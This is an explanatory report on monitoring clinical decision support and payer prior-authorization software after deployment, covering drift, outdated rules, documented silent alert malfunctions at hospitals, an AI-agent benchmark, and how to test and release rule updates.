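# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment: rule updates, drift, anomaly detection and human audit

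## What these systems do and how they are monitored

Hospitals and insurers use software to compare a patient's record with a written standard of care or coverage. In a hospital, the standard is usually a clinical guideline, and the software is called clinical decision support (CDS). It gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Payers are insurers or public programmes that pay for care and set coverage criteria. They apply their own policies, often through prior authorization, which requires a provider to get the payer's approval before supplying certain services or drugs.

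When clinical AI software is deployed, it fits the current guidelines, codes and patients. Guideline committees then revise their recommendations, payers rewrite their policies, coding bodies retire old codes, and the mix of patients shifts. The software keeps running, and its wrong answers can look exactly like right ones. Monitoring after deployment aims to find these wrong answers. How hard they are to find depends on how the software produces its answers.

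### The path of a request

*Beyond the threshold*, a paper on the use of evidence at the point of care, describes the common framework for interactive clinical decision support (CDS). An event in the patient's record, called the trigger, starts the process. Rules or statistical algorithms then process structured patient data and return an output, called the intervention, which can range from a generic alert to a display tailored to the patient.

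The trial protocol *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes one such system in general practice, for patients with an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A plug-in to the doctor's record system responds when someone opens the patient's record, adds a laboratory result, changes the medication or updates the problem list. It sends the last 12 months of laboratory results, the active medication and the list of diagnoses to a remote server, where a rule engine evaluates them. The doctor then gets feedback on the current treatment that doesn't interrupt the work on screen. A hospital's record system can run the same sequence.

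A simplified rule might show such a reminder if the patient's diagnoses include atrial fibrillation, their stroke-risk score is above a threshold, and their medication list contains no anticoagulant. Someone has to define each of these terms in codes. "Anticoagulant" is defined by a value set, which is a list of codes that the rule treats as one concept. If a patient takes an anticoagulant that is missing from the list, the rule does not count it as one. A ruleset is one dated version of the criteria, code lists and thresholds that a system applies.

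Prior authorization involves more steps and more people. In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders an MRI scan of the lower back, which the payer covers only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The doctor's staff check whether the scan needs authorization and send the clinical documents. The payer, or its software, extracts the diagnosis, the weeks of physiotherapy and any earlier scan from structured fields and from free-text notes or faxes. If these facts meet the criterion, the payer can approve the request at once. Otherwise the request goes to a person.

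*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents described below, sets out what happens next at a payer. A nurse compares the request with the clinical criteria and can approve it, hold it for more information or pass it to a physician. The physician may call the requesting doctor before deciding. The payer then records a full approval, partial approval or denial and sends a letter. A denial can be appealed to an independent reviewer and, if the appeal fails, reviewed outside the company.

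Payers deny requests for administrative reasons or for lack of medical necessity, and the type of denial affects what they allow software to do. An administrative denial means the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network or the request is incomplete. A denial for lack of medical necessity is a clinical judgement that the request does not meet the payer's criteria for reasonable and needed care.

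### Three kinds of system

The oldest and simplest kind is a set of if-then rules. In German nursing homes, a system described in *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* covers 78 possible nursing interventions, 43 for mobility and 35 for pain. Most of its rules use between two and ten indicators from the residents' documentation to recommend an intervention or advise against it. Experts wrote the rules, and anyone who knows the notation can read them. Rules can also be traced to their source if they are well documented. In CAREPATH, a project for patients with several chronic conditions, *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* lists each rule's purpose, triggering condition and an identifier that begins with the title of its guideline section, such as "Hypertension 1", so staff can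 find the related rules when that section changes.

Developers fit a predictive model to historical cases instead of writing its rules by hand. The model uses the patterns in those cases to make a forecast for a new one, such as the patient's risk of deterioration or the care setting they will probably need after discharge. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can repeat the insurer's wrongful denials, and that the training data may lag behind changes in coverage policy. The model also gives little information about why it favours approval or denial, which makes the result hard for a doctor to contest.

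Language models, the third kind, can extract facts from a policy manual or a clinical note and draft a letter. The drafts they produce for providers are already good. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that physicians had validated. All three averaged above 97% on the scoring rubric, and the evaluation detected no invented clinical facts. The letters were weaker on the administrative details that payers' workflows require, and the study did not track real decisions on the letters.

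Many products combine more than one kind of system. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that pairs a language model with symbolic rules. It retrieves the relevant passages of a coverage policy, arranges them as explicit facts and rules, and produces a rationale that a human reviewer can check. This cut the cost of running the language model by 44% and raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false findings, by 4.5%.

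The distinction matters for monitoring because each kind of system stores the standard it applies in a different place. In an if-then system, the standard is a line that someone can edit. In a predictive model, it is spread across parameters that change only when someone retrains or otherwise adjusts the model. A language model that reads the policy when it makes a decision can in principle follow a new policy as soon as someone replaces the document, though its training may still affect how it interprets the text.

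### How Medicaid programmes and plans use automation

MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (June 2026) is the fullest recent account of payers' practice. MACPAC is the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Its staff reviewed laws and literature and interviewed state agencies, private managed care plans, software vendors, providers and beneficiaries' representatives. In the report, "automation" means both AI and plain rules.

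All the states and plans interviewed used some form of automation, most often if-then algorithms that apply clinical criteria for medical necessity. They used it most for imaging, dental services, drugs and durable medical equipment such as wheelchairs. Several of the tools are not used to decide medical necessity. One state lets caseworkers ask a chatbot about its long-term care manual. Other tools turn faxed requests into searchable documents or summarise reviewers' notes for appeals.

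Only some of the interviewees let tools make decisions. Those who did all told MACPAC that the tools approve requests or refer them to a clinician, but do not deny them for lack of medical necessity. One state does automate administrative denials, for instance when a request is incomplete or the service needs no authorization. Its system sends the provider the reason and requests a new submission if needed.

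This is self-reported by organizations with good reason to stress human review, and MACPAC found that regulators have little means of checking it. The division of labour is still plausible, because most requests end in approval and automating the easy ones saves a payer a good deal of work. But a faulty rule can approve a request that fails the criteria, and neither patient nor doctor has reason to complain. It can also refer a request that it should have approved, which makes the patient wait and gives the reviewer a case that looks doubtful.

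AI in the narrower sense is less common than rules, but not rare. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. In that survey, 37% of insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. MACPAC describes AI in Medicaid prior authorization as at an early stage, and further along in managed care plans than in programmes states run directly.

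### How well AI agents carry out payer policy

Vendors now propose to hand over the whole workflow to AI agents, which are language models that operate other software by themselves over many steps. Chen and colleagues built CHI-Bench (χ-Bench) to test this. Most of their lead team works at the company Actava AI. The benchmark has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three jobs: submitting a prior authorization for a provider, reviewing one for a payer, and managing the care of high-risk patients. The agent works in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications with invented patients. Its handbook, developed with Johns Hopkins Medicine, contains 1,290 documents that set out the procedures, coverage policies and clinical criteria. A run succeeds only if it passes both fixed checks on the final state of the case and review by a language model, and the headline score gives no partial credit.

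The team tested 30 combinations of a model and the program that connects it to its tools, three times per task. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of all its runs (95% interval roughly 20 to 37%) and 41.3% of its payer review runs.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Best overall, single attempt | 28.0% |
| Same agent, success in all three attempts | 18.7% |
| Best on payer review | 41.3% |
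| Best on provider submissions | 29.3% |
| All 25 tasks of a job in one session (two agents, average) | 3.8% |
| Provider agent and payer agent working a case together | 0% |

On the payer-review tasks, Opus 4.6 solved ten of the 25 on every attempt and 14 on none. Comparing repeated runs would therefore have exposed almost none of its errors, and an organization would need someone who knows the right answer to catch them. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved twelve tasks at least once but only three every time, so comparing its runs could catch many of its errors.

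Chen and colleagues also sorted the 5,886 failed runs by cause. Errors of clinical or protocol judgement made up 35.4%. In 23.3% the agent never took a required final step, and in 15.6% it got stuck, gave up or ran out of time. A payer would notice most of those stalled cases because they stay open. In another 13.2%, the agent misread the text of a criterion. These errors are harder to notice because some are in finished decisions that show no obvious sign of error. Invented facts, the best-known fault of language models, accounted for under 1%.

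The exact scores call for caution because the task set is small and has no strong human baseline. The judge was itself a Claude model. When GLM-5.2 judged the same work instead, the leader's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, nearly closing the gap. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. The handbook stays fixed throughout, so the benchmark measures how well an agent applies a policy but not how it copes when the policy changes. Even so, the gap between 97% on drafting a letter and 28% on finishing a case suggests that an agent's skill at drafting letters is a poor guide to whether it can finish cases.

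### Drift and outdated rules

Drift is a change after deployment in the data, or in the relation between the data and the correct answer, that can make a system less accurate. A model uses inputs, X, to predict an outcome, Y. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) define the same three types of drift, based on which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

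| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | A hospital starts to admit older patients |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X given Y) | Influenza becomes more common in winter |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), what the inputs imply | P(X) | A new treatment lowers the risk that a given set of findings used to carry |

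These are pure types. A real event such as the COVID-19 pandemic can move several parts of the distribution at once.

An outdated rule still runs as built although the guideline or payer policy behind it has changed. In the MRI example, suppose the payer cuts the required physiotherapy from six weeks to four. The patients are the same, but the definition of a correct answer has changed. If c_old(X) is the answer under the old policy and c_new(X) the answer under the new one, the rule's error rate from the effective date is the probability that the two differ. If 80 of every 1,000 requests record four or five weeks of physiotherapy and meet every other criterion, the old rule gets 8% of requests wrong. A statistical test on the inputs does not detect these errors, because the inputs have not changed. They may change later, once doctors learn of the new policy and send requests sooner.

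Dolin and colleagues, who write only about predictive models, count new medical guidelines among the causes of concept drift. This is reasonable for a model that predicts reviewers' decisions, because reviewers begin to approve what they used to refuse, so P(Y given X) changes. But testing for this drift requires decisions made under the new policy, and if reviewers rely on the same outdated rule, their decisions will not show the change either. Unlike most drift, a policy change comes with a dated document, which someone can use to correct the rule before any case goes wrong.

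### The five safeguards

Organizations have five main ways to prevent or detect such faults. With controlled rule updates, staff track changes to the guidelines and policies behind each rule, and they test and date every new version of the ruleset before release. Automatic anomaly detection compares the stream of inputs and decisions with its usual pattern and raises an alarm when they diverge. In outcome tracking, analysts compare the system's answers with what later turned out to be right, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a denial overturned on appeal. In staffed review, a person checks each flagged case, either before or after the decision takes effect. A periodic human audit is a planned check of a sample of cases, including unflagged ones.

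## How they fail without anyone noticing

A silent failure is wrong or missing output that produces no error message and no user reports. Most documented cases involve rule-based alerts in hospitals, because record systems log each alert and researchers can search the logs years later. The best-known cases date from 2009 to 2015, and one of the two hospitals where they occurred has since replaced the record system involved, but newer reports describe much the same causes.

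### A code changes in another system

In February 2013, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating an alert in the hospital's record system for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert should suggest a thyroid test when a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has not had a thyroid test in the past year. It failed to appear for several test patients who qualified. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the rule, which still searched for code 40.

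The fault took a long time to show. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Patients who started later had the new code, but their alerts weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the number of alerts didn't change in the first year. It then fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped the drug and others started it.

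The researchers estimated the loss by fitting a linear model to the alert's daily counts from the periods when it worked, adjusting for the long-term trend and for weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, which left 9,774 missing, or about 29% of the expected total. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert several times.

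A similar fault occurred at Oregon Health and Science University. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five years of logs for 226 alerts there and confirmed four malfunctions. One involved enoxaparin, an anticoagulant that the hospital wanted doctors to order through a standard form, which also recorded who was managing the patient's anticoagulation. Analysts had put a dummy entry for enoxaparin in the drug list, and choosing it triggered an alert that sent the doctor to the form. In 2015, during routine pharmacy maintenance, staff compiled a new drug list that contained the real entry instead. Doctors then ordered the drug directly, and the alert fired fewer than ten times a month, down from between 60 and 100. It still fired occasionally because some doctors had saved the dummy entry in their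 personal lists.

In both hospitals, leftover entries kept the alert working for some patients, so a check for alerts that had stopped altogether would have missed both faults.

Some alerts depend on administrative codes. Another Oregon alert reminded staff in a blood-cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped after March 2014 because the clinic's "department" no longer existed in the record system. The system uses departments mainly for scheduling and billing. Staff create and close them often, and people working in the clinic may not see the change.

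### Lists that omit a drug or include the wrong one

Alerts can fail when a new product comes out, as well as when codes change. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) sorted 68 cases from 14 US sites by cause, effect and means of discovery. In one case, an alert suggested an annual blood test for patients on carbamazepine, using a list of the drug's codes to identify them. When a new brand, Equetro, came onto the market, the hospital added it to the drug dictionary but not to the alert's list, so doctors got no reminder for patients who took it.

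One remedy is to define the list by ingredient, so that new brands join it automatically. But this can let in products that don't belong there. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes examples from a series of nine cases. One organization had an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included the ingredient varenicline, which is taken as a tablet to stop smoking. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray joined the list automatically. Smokers who used it then counted as already treated, so the alert no longer appeared for them. Several organizations had the same problem with timolol, a beta-blocker that people with glaucoma use as eye drops. Heart patients who used the drops counted as taking a beta-blocker,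 so their doctors got no suggestion to prescribe one.

A faulty list can cause a missing alert or a wrong one, depending on its role in the rule. Many alerts have the form "show the alert if the patient is in group T and not in group S". For the smoking alert, T is current smokers and S is people taking a drug to help them quit. Either list can wrongly omit or include entries.

| List | A code is missing from it | It contains a code that doesn't belong |
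|---|---|---|
| T, which triggers the alert | Missing alert: patients on Equetro get no reminder | Wrong alert: a blood-level reminder for patients who use cyclosporine only as eye drops |
| S, which suppresses the alert | Wrong alert: a laboratory gives its thyroid test a new code, and the reminder continues after the test | Missing alert: smokers who use the varenicline spray |

Changing a single code can silence one alert and make another appear too often, if the first fires when the code is present and the second fires when it is absent. Payers' rulesets also depend on code lists. If a covered procedure gets a new billing code and the payer's list isn't updated, requests under the new code can fail to match and go to a reviewer, even though nothing about them is doubtful.

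### Miscoded data that reached many patients

The QRISK2 calculator estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system for British general practices. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, the tool lacked some clinical codes when it was added, and errors in translating its codes into SystmOne's own scheme made the problem worse. A missing code can hide a risk factor and lower the score, and a wrong translation can add a risk factor the patient doesn't have.

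TPP identified the errors in April 2016. A letter to practices, which the doctors' magazine Pulse put online, warned that scores since 2009 might have been inaccurate. Scores could be wrong when the calculator filled in the details from the patient's record, but were correct when a doctor cleared the form and typed them in. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that scores could have been too high or too low but judged the overall risk to patients low. General practitioners had to review every affected patient, though TPP expected only a "handful" to need a new appointment because the error had pushed their score across a treatment threshold.

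The harm may have been small, but the fault could have lasted for seven years in a widely used tool. A calculator returns a number whether or not the number is right, so counting its outputs won't reveal the fault. Comparing them with past outputs won't either if the fault was there from the first day. Alerts are often wrong from the start too. In 37 of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues collected in 2018, the alert had been wrong since it went live.

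A larger case arose at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which was moving its hospitals to a new Oracle record system one site at a time. Hospitals on the old and new systems exchanged drug data through a repository. Healthcare IT News' *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR* reports testimony by the VA's deputy inspector general that drug identifiers from the new system were corrupted on the way to the repository when the mail-order pharmacy filled certain prescriptions. Hospitals on the old system used these identifiers to check new prescriptions for interactions and allergies, so their software still ran the checks but used the wrong drug data.

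The wrong entries went back to October 2020. Staff at a site on the old system noticed an incorrect medication order on 31 March 2023 while prescribing for a patient from a new site, according to The Hospitalist. A speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing said that 250,000 or more veterans might be affected. Oracle and the VA office in charge of the project had not tested whether the data were still accurate after transmission, according to FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*. Oracle corrected the software, but this did not correct the entries already in the repository, and the data of about 120,000 patients were still wrong when the deputy inspector general testified. The VA's Office of Inspector General also found that nobody had told the affected patients about the risk.

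### Rules that staff edit or leave switched off

After the amiodarone discovery, the Brigham researchers drew a graph for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts. One graph immediately looked wrong. It showed that an alert reminding doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds had abruptly begun to fire less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. State law requires regular lead testing of children, and the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

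The researchers could not find the cause in the logs. The log in which staff had to document every edit showed no change to the rule since 2006. An automatic log did show edits, but a software fault had made their order and dates unrecoverable. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and compared earlier and later versions of the rule. Someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without filling in which values should match. The system treated an empty condition as false, and the rule required every condition to be true, so the alert could not appear for any child.

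The researchers suspect that an analyst meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. Testing at the time covered only the rule the analyst intended to change, so it would not have exposed the error. The estimated loss, by the same linear method, was 176,708 alerts over 850 days, or about 208 a day. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording it.

Two of the Oregon faults also began with the staff who maintained the rules. One alert warned doctors when they were about to discharge a patient who had not yet received an ordered influenza vaccination. Analysts switched it off by hand after each influenza season and on again before the next. In 2011–12 and 2014–15 nobody switched it on, because the analyst who normally did so was on leave. In the seasons between, it worked normally, so a check then would have found nothing wrong.

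The other fault is still partly unexplained. An alert for patients with coronary artery disease suggested an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin if they weren't taking one. In October 2010 someone edited the rule so that anticoagulants would satisfy it too. The alert should then have appeared less often, but the number of alerts at least doubled, from about 200 a month, and later fell to just below its old level. Kassakian and colleagues consulted pharmacy specialists, who could explain neither change. The record system overwrote the old version of a rule with each edit, which makes such changes hard to explain years later. The researchers also couldn't classify nine other suspicious patterns, several of which they thought were probably malfunctions.

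Analysts can also break a rule without editing it. In another of the 68 cases, several rules shared one value set for coronary artery disease. An analyst corrected the value set to repair one rule and unknowingly damaged another.

### Upgrades and outside services

The most dramatic fault at the Brigham followed a software upgrade. Programmers had added a command to stop variables in one part of the code from clashing with variables of the same name elsewhere. They meant it to make the code easier to maintain without affecting the reminders. Over the next few days, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times each. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. The system produced 1,240,017 alerts in that period instead of the expected 380,835.

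Users reported this fault at once, but software faults can also silently suppress alerts or change their content. In the 2018 collection, defects in the record software caused ten of the 68 cases and nearly always appeared during upgrades. Another seven arose when staff moved rules between environments, for example from a test system to the live one. An analyst might copy a rule but not the value set it needs.

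A rule can also fail because of a fault in a separate service it depends on. The Brigham's own alert for patients with coronary disease and no antiplatelet drug used a drug classification service to identify antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to report that no drug belonged to that class. For the next 19 days, the alert appeared for coronary patients who were already taking aspirin, and the hospital's doctors saw 94,343 alerts instead of about 24,751. They complained almost immediately, but the technical teams needed weeks to find and fix the cause.

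Another hospital sent imaging orders to an external tool that assessed whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault stopped the tool's answers from arriving for four days. Doctors saw no alerts and ordered scans as usual, and nobody complained. Staff learned of the fault only because automated monitoring showed that a rule that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing. The general practice system for stroke prevention described earlier also depends on a connection, because it sends patient data to a remote rule engine.

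### The policy or the practice changes and the rule does not

Mayo Clinic had an alert that told staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match a known infection. In April 2023 staff began overriding it far more often, and it came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, report that technical staff found no error in the rule and no change to it. But Mayo's masking policy had changed at about that time, from universal masking for COVID-19 to masks only around high-risk patients.

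The policy was probably not the only cause. Most of the overrides came from one site, where many nurses were new and considered infection surveillance outside their job. The alert was also originally a tool for infection-control administrators, and Mayo later extended it to nurses and doctors. The researchers recommended going back to showing it only to the administrators.

This outdated rule attracted attention because it interrupted people too often. An outdated rule that triggers too rarely is much harder to notice. For example, if a guideline lowers the starting age for a screening test from 50 to 45, a reminder still set to 50 is correct for everyone it reaches, and the number of reminders stays the same. The only sign of the fault is that patients aged 45 to 49 get no reminders.

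Studies of malfunctions are a poor guide to how common outdated rules are. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as an event in which decision support "does not work as designed or expected". A rule that follows an old guideline still works as designed, and none of the ten causes in their classification is a changed guideline. This gap in the evidence matters especially for payers, who can rewrite their coverage policies whenever they choose.

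Changes in the mix of patients are also hard to detect from a predictive model's output. The model can lose accuracy as the mix shifts and still return as many scores as before, in the same format.

### Superseded guidelines and replaced models

A language model can give outdated advice in two ways. It may answer from its training data, which stops at some date and may contain far more text about a long-standing recommendation than about its recent replacement. It may also retrieve an outdated document, for instance if a payer's library holds both the old and new editions of a policy. In the earlier MRI example, a model that retrieved the old edition could refer a request with five weeks of physiotherapy to a reviewer and quote the six-week criterion word for word. A reviewer who compared the quotation with its source would find that they matched, and would notice the error only by checking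 the edition's date.

Exams of general medical knowledge are a weak test for outdated advice, because old and new guidelines agree on most questions. A better test would cover only recommendations that changed on a known date. The tester would ask the model each question with and without the current guideline text, then count the answers that match the old version.

Replacing the model can change decisions even if the policy stays the same. A vendor may move its customers to a newer model without any change to the customers' documents, instructions or code. In the χ-Bench payer reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed the same tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.5's results often varied between attempts. A payer that switched from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 would have more intermittent errors instead of mostly repeatable ones.

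Average accuracy can hide a switch from one model to another. Suppose the old model gets 8% of requests wrong and the new one gets a different 8% wrong. Both are 92% accurate, but if the only choices are to approve or to refer, they disagree on 16% of requests. Some patients would get a different answer than they would have a week earlier, although no policy had changed.

### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

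Of the four faults at the Brigham, the two that suppressed alerts continued for years, much longer than the two that produced too many alerts, which drew complaints at once.

| Fault | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone code | 9,774 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Edit to the lead-test rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers' graphs of past alerts |
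| Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users' reports |
| Drug classification service | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users' reports |

A wrong alert is visible on the doctor's screen, but to notice a missing one, the doctor has to remember that the rule exists and realise that this patient meets its conditions. Doctors who rely on the reminder are therefore unlikely to notice that it's gone. The size of the error doesn't explain the difference, since the lead-test fault involved more than twice as many alerts as the classification fault.

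Chance makes a failed alert even harder to notice. Suppose one patient in 500 qualifies for an alert and a doctor sees 20 patients a day. Even if the alert works perfectly, the probability that she goes 40 working days without seeing it is 0.998 to the power of 800, or about 20%, so she can infer very little from two months without one. Across 500 such doctors, the alert should appear about 20 times a day, and one day without any in their combined log, which no individual user sees, would be a clear sign of a fault.

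The 2022 series on medication routes fits this explanation. Wright and colleagues report that users' comments exposed three of the nine faults, and all three caused unnecessary alerts. One doctor had dismissed a reminder with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" One of the researchers discovered that the smoking alert was missing after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and checked his hospital's value sets.

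The larger 2018 collection probably understates missing alerts for the same reason. Users had reported 37 of its 68 cases. The rule fired when it should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when it should have in 18. Most of the cases came from people who already knew about them, so the collection favours faults that someone could see. In Oregon, where the researchers searched the logs themselves, three of the four confirmed faults were missing alerts. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four before the search. Four cases are too few for a reliable ratio, and some of them also appear in the 2018 collection, but the difference is consistent with users mostly reporting what appears on the screen.

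Even when users notice an error, the people who can fix it don't always find out. At Mayo Clinic, eleven interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in hospital care. Users overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the remaining alerts about 75% of the time. People who dismiss most alerts have little reason to stop and report a faulty one. At the Brigham, users often knew about faults that software developers and safety managers were mostly unaware of.

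In their 2016 study, Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Respondents could name several causes; 18 blamed upgrades of the record software, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. The sample came from a professional mailing list, and people with a fault to report may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 is not an estimate for all hospitals. These hospitals relied mainly on users to find faults. Twenty-four officers had learned of faults from users' reports, nine from ongoing testing and six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very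 confident or not confident at all.

Researchers find more faults when they monitor an alert closely. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes how researchers monitored one alert, for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, throughout a clinical trial. They found eight malfunctions in its development and use, most often caused by mistakes in designing or building the rule. Doctors' feedback helped explain the malfunctions, but the researchers also had to review patients' charts.

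## Updating the rules and releasing each change

When a payer cuts its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to four, its software team can have a corrected rule ready the day the change takes effect if they hear of it in time, find everything that depends on the requirement and test the new version. Hospitals must do the same work when a guideline, drug list or laboratory code changes.

### From a changed policy to a tested rule

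Some changes come on a schedule. In the United States, new diagnosis codes take effect every 1 October and new procedure codes every 1 January. Guideline committees and payers publish when they choose, so someone has to follow their announcements. Changes inside the organization, such as the Brigham's new code for amiodarone, are the hardest to notice because they are often unannounced. A hospital can require anyone who renumbers or retires a drug, test or department to check first which rules use it.

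That check needs an inventory that links each rule to its guideline or policy and to the value sets, data fields and outside services it uses. Staff should also be able to look up every rule that uses a given value set. The analyst who corrected a shared list of coronary artery disease codes for one rule damaged another, and this search would have shown beforehand that both rules used the list.

Hospitals that buy their rules depend on the vendor for some of this information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that a US regulation of 28 October 2026 removes the requirement for certified record software to provide part of this information, the "source attributes", which describe what the software's decision support is based on. Most of the regulation's removals take effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals that want these details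 may have to ask for them in their contracts.

A criterion can also appear outside the ruleset. The six-week requirement may be in the doctors' order form, the template for denial letters, the reviewers' handbook and a language model's instructions. If the payer corrects only the rule, the software will approve a request with five weeks of physiotherapy while the order form still requires six.

Rewriting the rule means turning the policy's words into conditions on data, which takes judgement. "Four weeks of physiotherapy" could mean 28 days between the first and last visit, or visits in four separate calendar weeks. The policy may not say whether physiotherapy for an earlier episode of back pain counts. A clinician and an analyst should settle these points together and record their reasons next to the rule, because the next person to edit the rule can't work out those reasons from the code.

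The team then stores the new ruleset as a separate version with its effective date, and keeps the old one. The payer must also decide which date governs a case. Suppose the four-week policy starts on 1 July, and on 25 June a doctor requests a scan for 8 July for a patient with five weeks of physiotherapy. If the request date governs, the old version applies and the request goes to a reviewer. If the service date governs, the new version applies and the software can approve the scan. A program that always uses the newest ruleset would apply the new criteria to an appeal in August, even if they were not in effect when the payer refused the request in June.

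The software may start applying a version later than the policy requires, so the team should also record the date it goes live. If the four-week policy starts on 1 July but the rule goes live on 10 July, the payer has nine days of requests to recheck. If the payer receives 200 requests a day and 8% fall between the old and new criteria, 144 requests are affected.

The first tests use invented cases on either side of the threshold. If the team interprets four weeks as 28 days, the five cases below can reveal several likely mistakes. All five meet every other criterion.

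| Physiotherapy on record | Old rule | New rule | Likely mistake if the new rule gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Review | Review | The rule treats a blank field as meeting the criterion |
| 27 days | Review | Review | The rule rounds up to whole weeks |
| 28 days | Review | Approve | The analyst wrote "more than" instead of "at least" |
| 41 days | Review | Approve | The old version is still running |
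| 42 days | Approve | Approve | The edit has damaged another part of the rule |

Invented test cases cover only the mistakes the team thought of. In replay testing, the team runs the old and new versions on the same past requests and inspects every case where the answers differ. In the MRI example, 80 of every 1,000 past requests should move from review to approval, and all of them should have at least four but less than six weeks of physiotherapy. Any other difference points to a mistake. Replaying the whole ruleset helps because an analyst may have edited the wrong rule. Replay testing would have immediately exposed the two empty conditions that stopped the Brigham's lead-test alert, because every alert for a two-year-old would have disappeared.

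A replay can still miss errors that leave a decision unchanged. Suppose 45 of the 80 requests record exactly four weeks and the analyst has written "more than four weeks". The replay then lists 35 changed decisions, all of them correct, but omits the other 45, which should also have changed. The team can catch this by counting the expected changes beforehand with a separate query.

Past requests come from doctors who knew the old policy. Many will have waited until the sixth week before asking, so a replay may underestimate how many requests will meet the new criterion. The team also has to use each record as it stood when the payer decided. Today's record includes later visits, which can make a request submitted after three weeks of physiotherapy look as if it followed eight.

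### Silent mode, release and the way back

In silent mode, the new version runs on live data but users don't see its output. Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital network that included the Brigham, made this a routine step after its first sites began using a new record system in 2015. New and revised alerts had to pass formal test scripts and then run silently for at least two weeks. Staff chose a two-week minimum because alert counts vary by day of the week, and comparing two consecutive weeks shows whether the pattern is stable.

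During the silent run, staff compared the number of alerts with the number expected from how many patients had the condition. They also read a random sample of charts. They checked again for at least two weeks after activation, and then an algorithm ran the checks weekly.

In 2018 the network reported on its first two years, when 248 new or revised interventions went through both stages. Before activation, staff found a malfunction or a significant chance to make the alert more accurate in 92 of them (37%). They found a problem just after activation in 45 (18%). The 37% includes alerts that worked as designed but could work better, so it is not a fault rate. The network was also still connecting hospitals to the new system, so faults may have been unusually common. But all these alerts had already passed the test scripts, so the silent run allowed staff to find problems that scripted testing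 had missed.

The problems after activation almost always arose when staff moved a rule from the test system to the live one. Partners practically eliminated these problems by changing how it moved rules.

One alert reminded doctors to enter a patient's main problem in the problem list. In silent mode it fired for more than 1,000 patients a day, and the charts showed that many of them were in emergency departments or surgical areas, where the reminder wasn't useful. Restricting it to admitted patients cut the number by about 80%. After activation, staff reviewed more charts and excluded more settings, along with patients whose main problem had already been resolved, which removed about half of the remaining alerts. The final version fired for fewer than 100 patients a day across the network.

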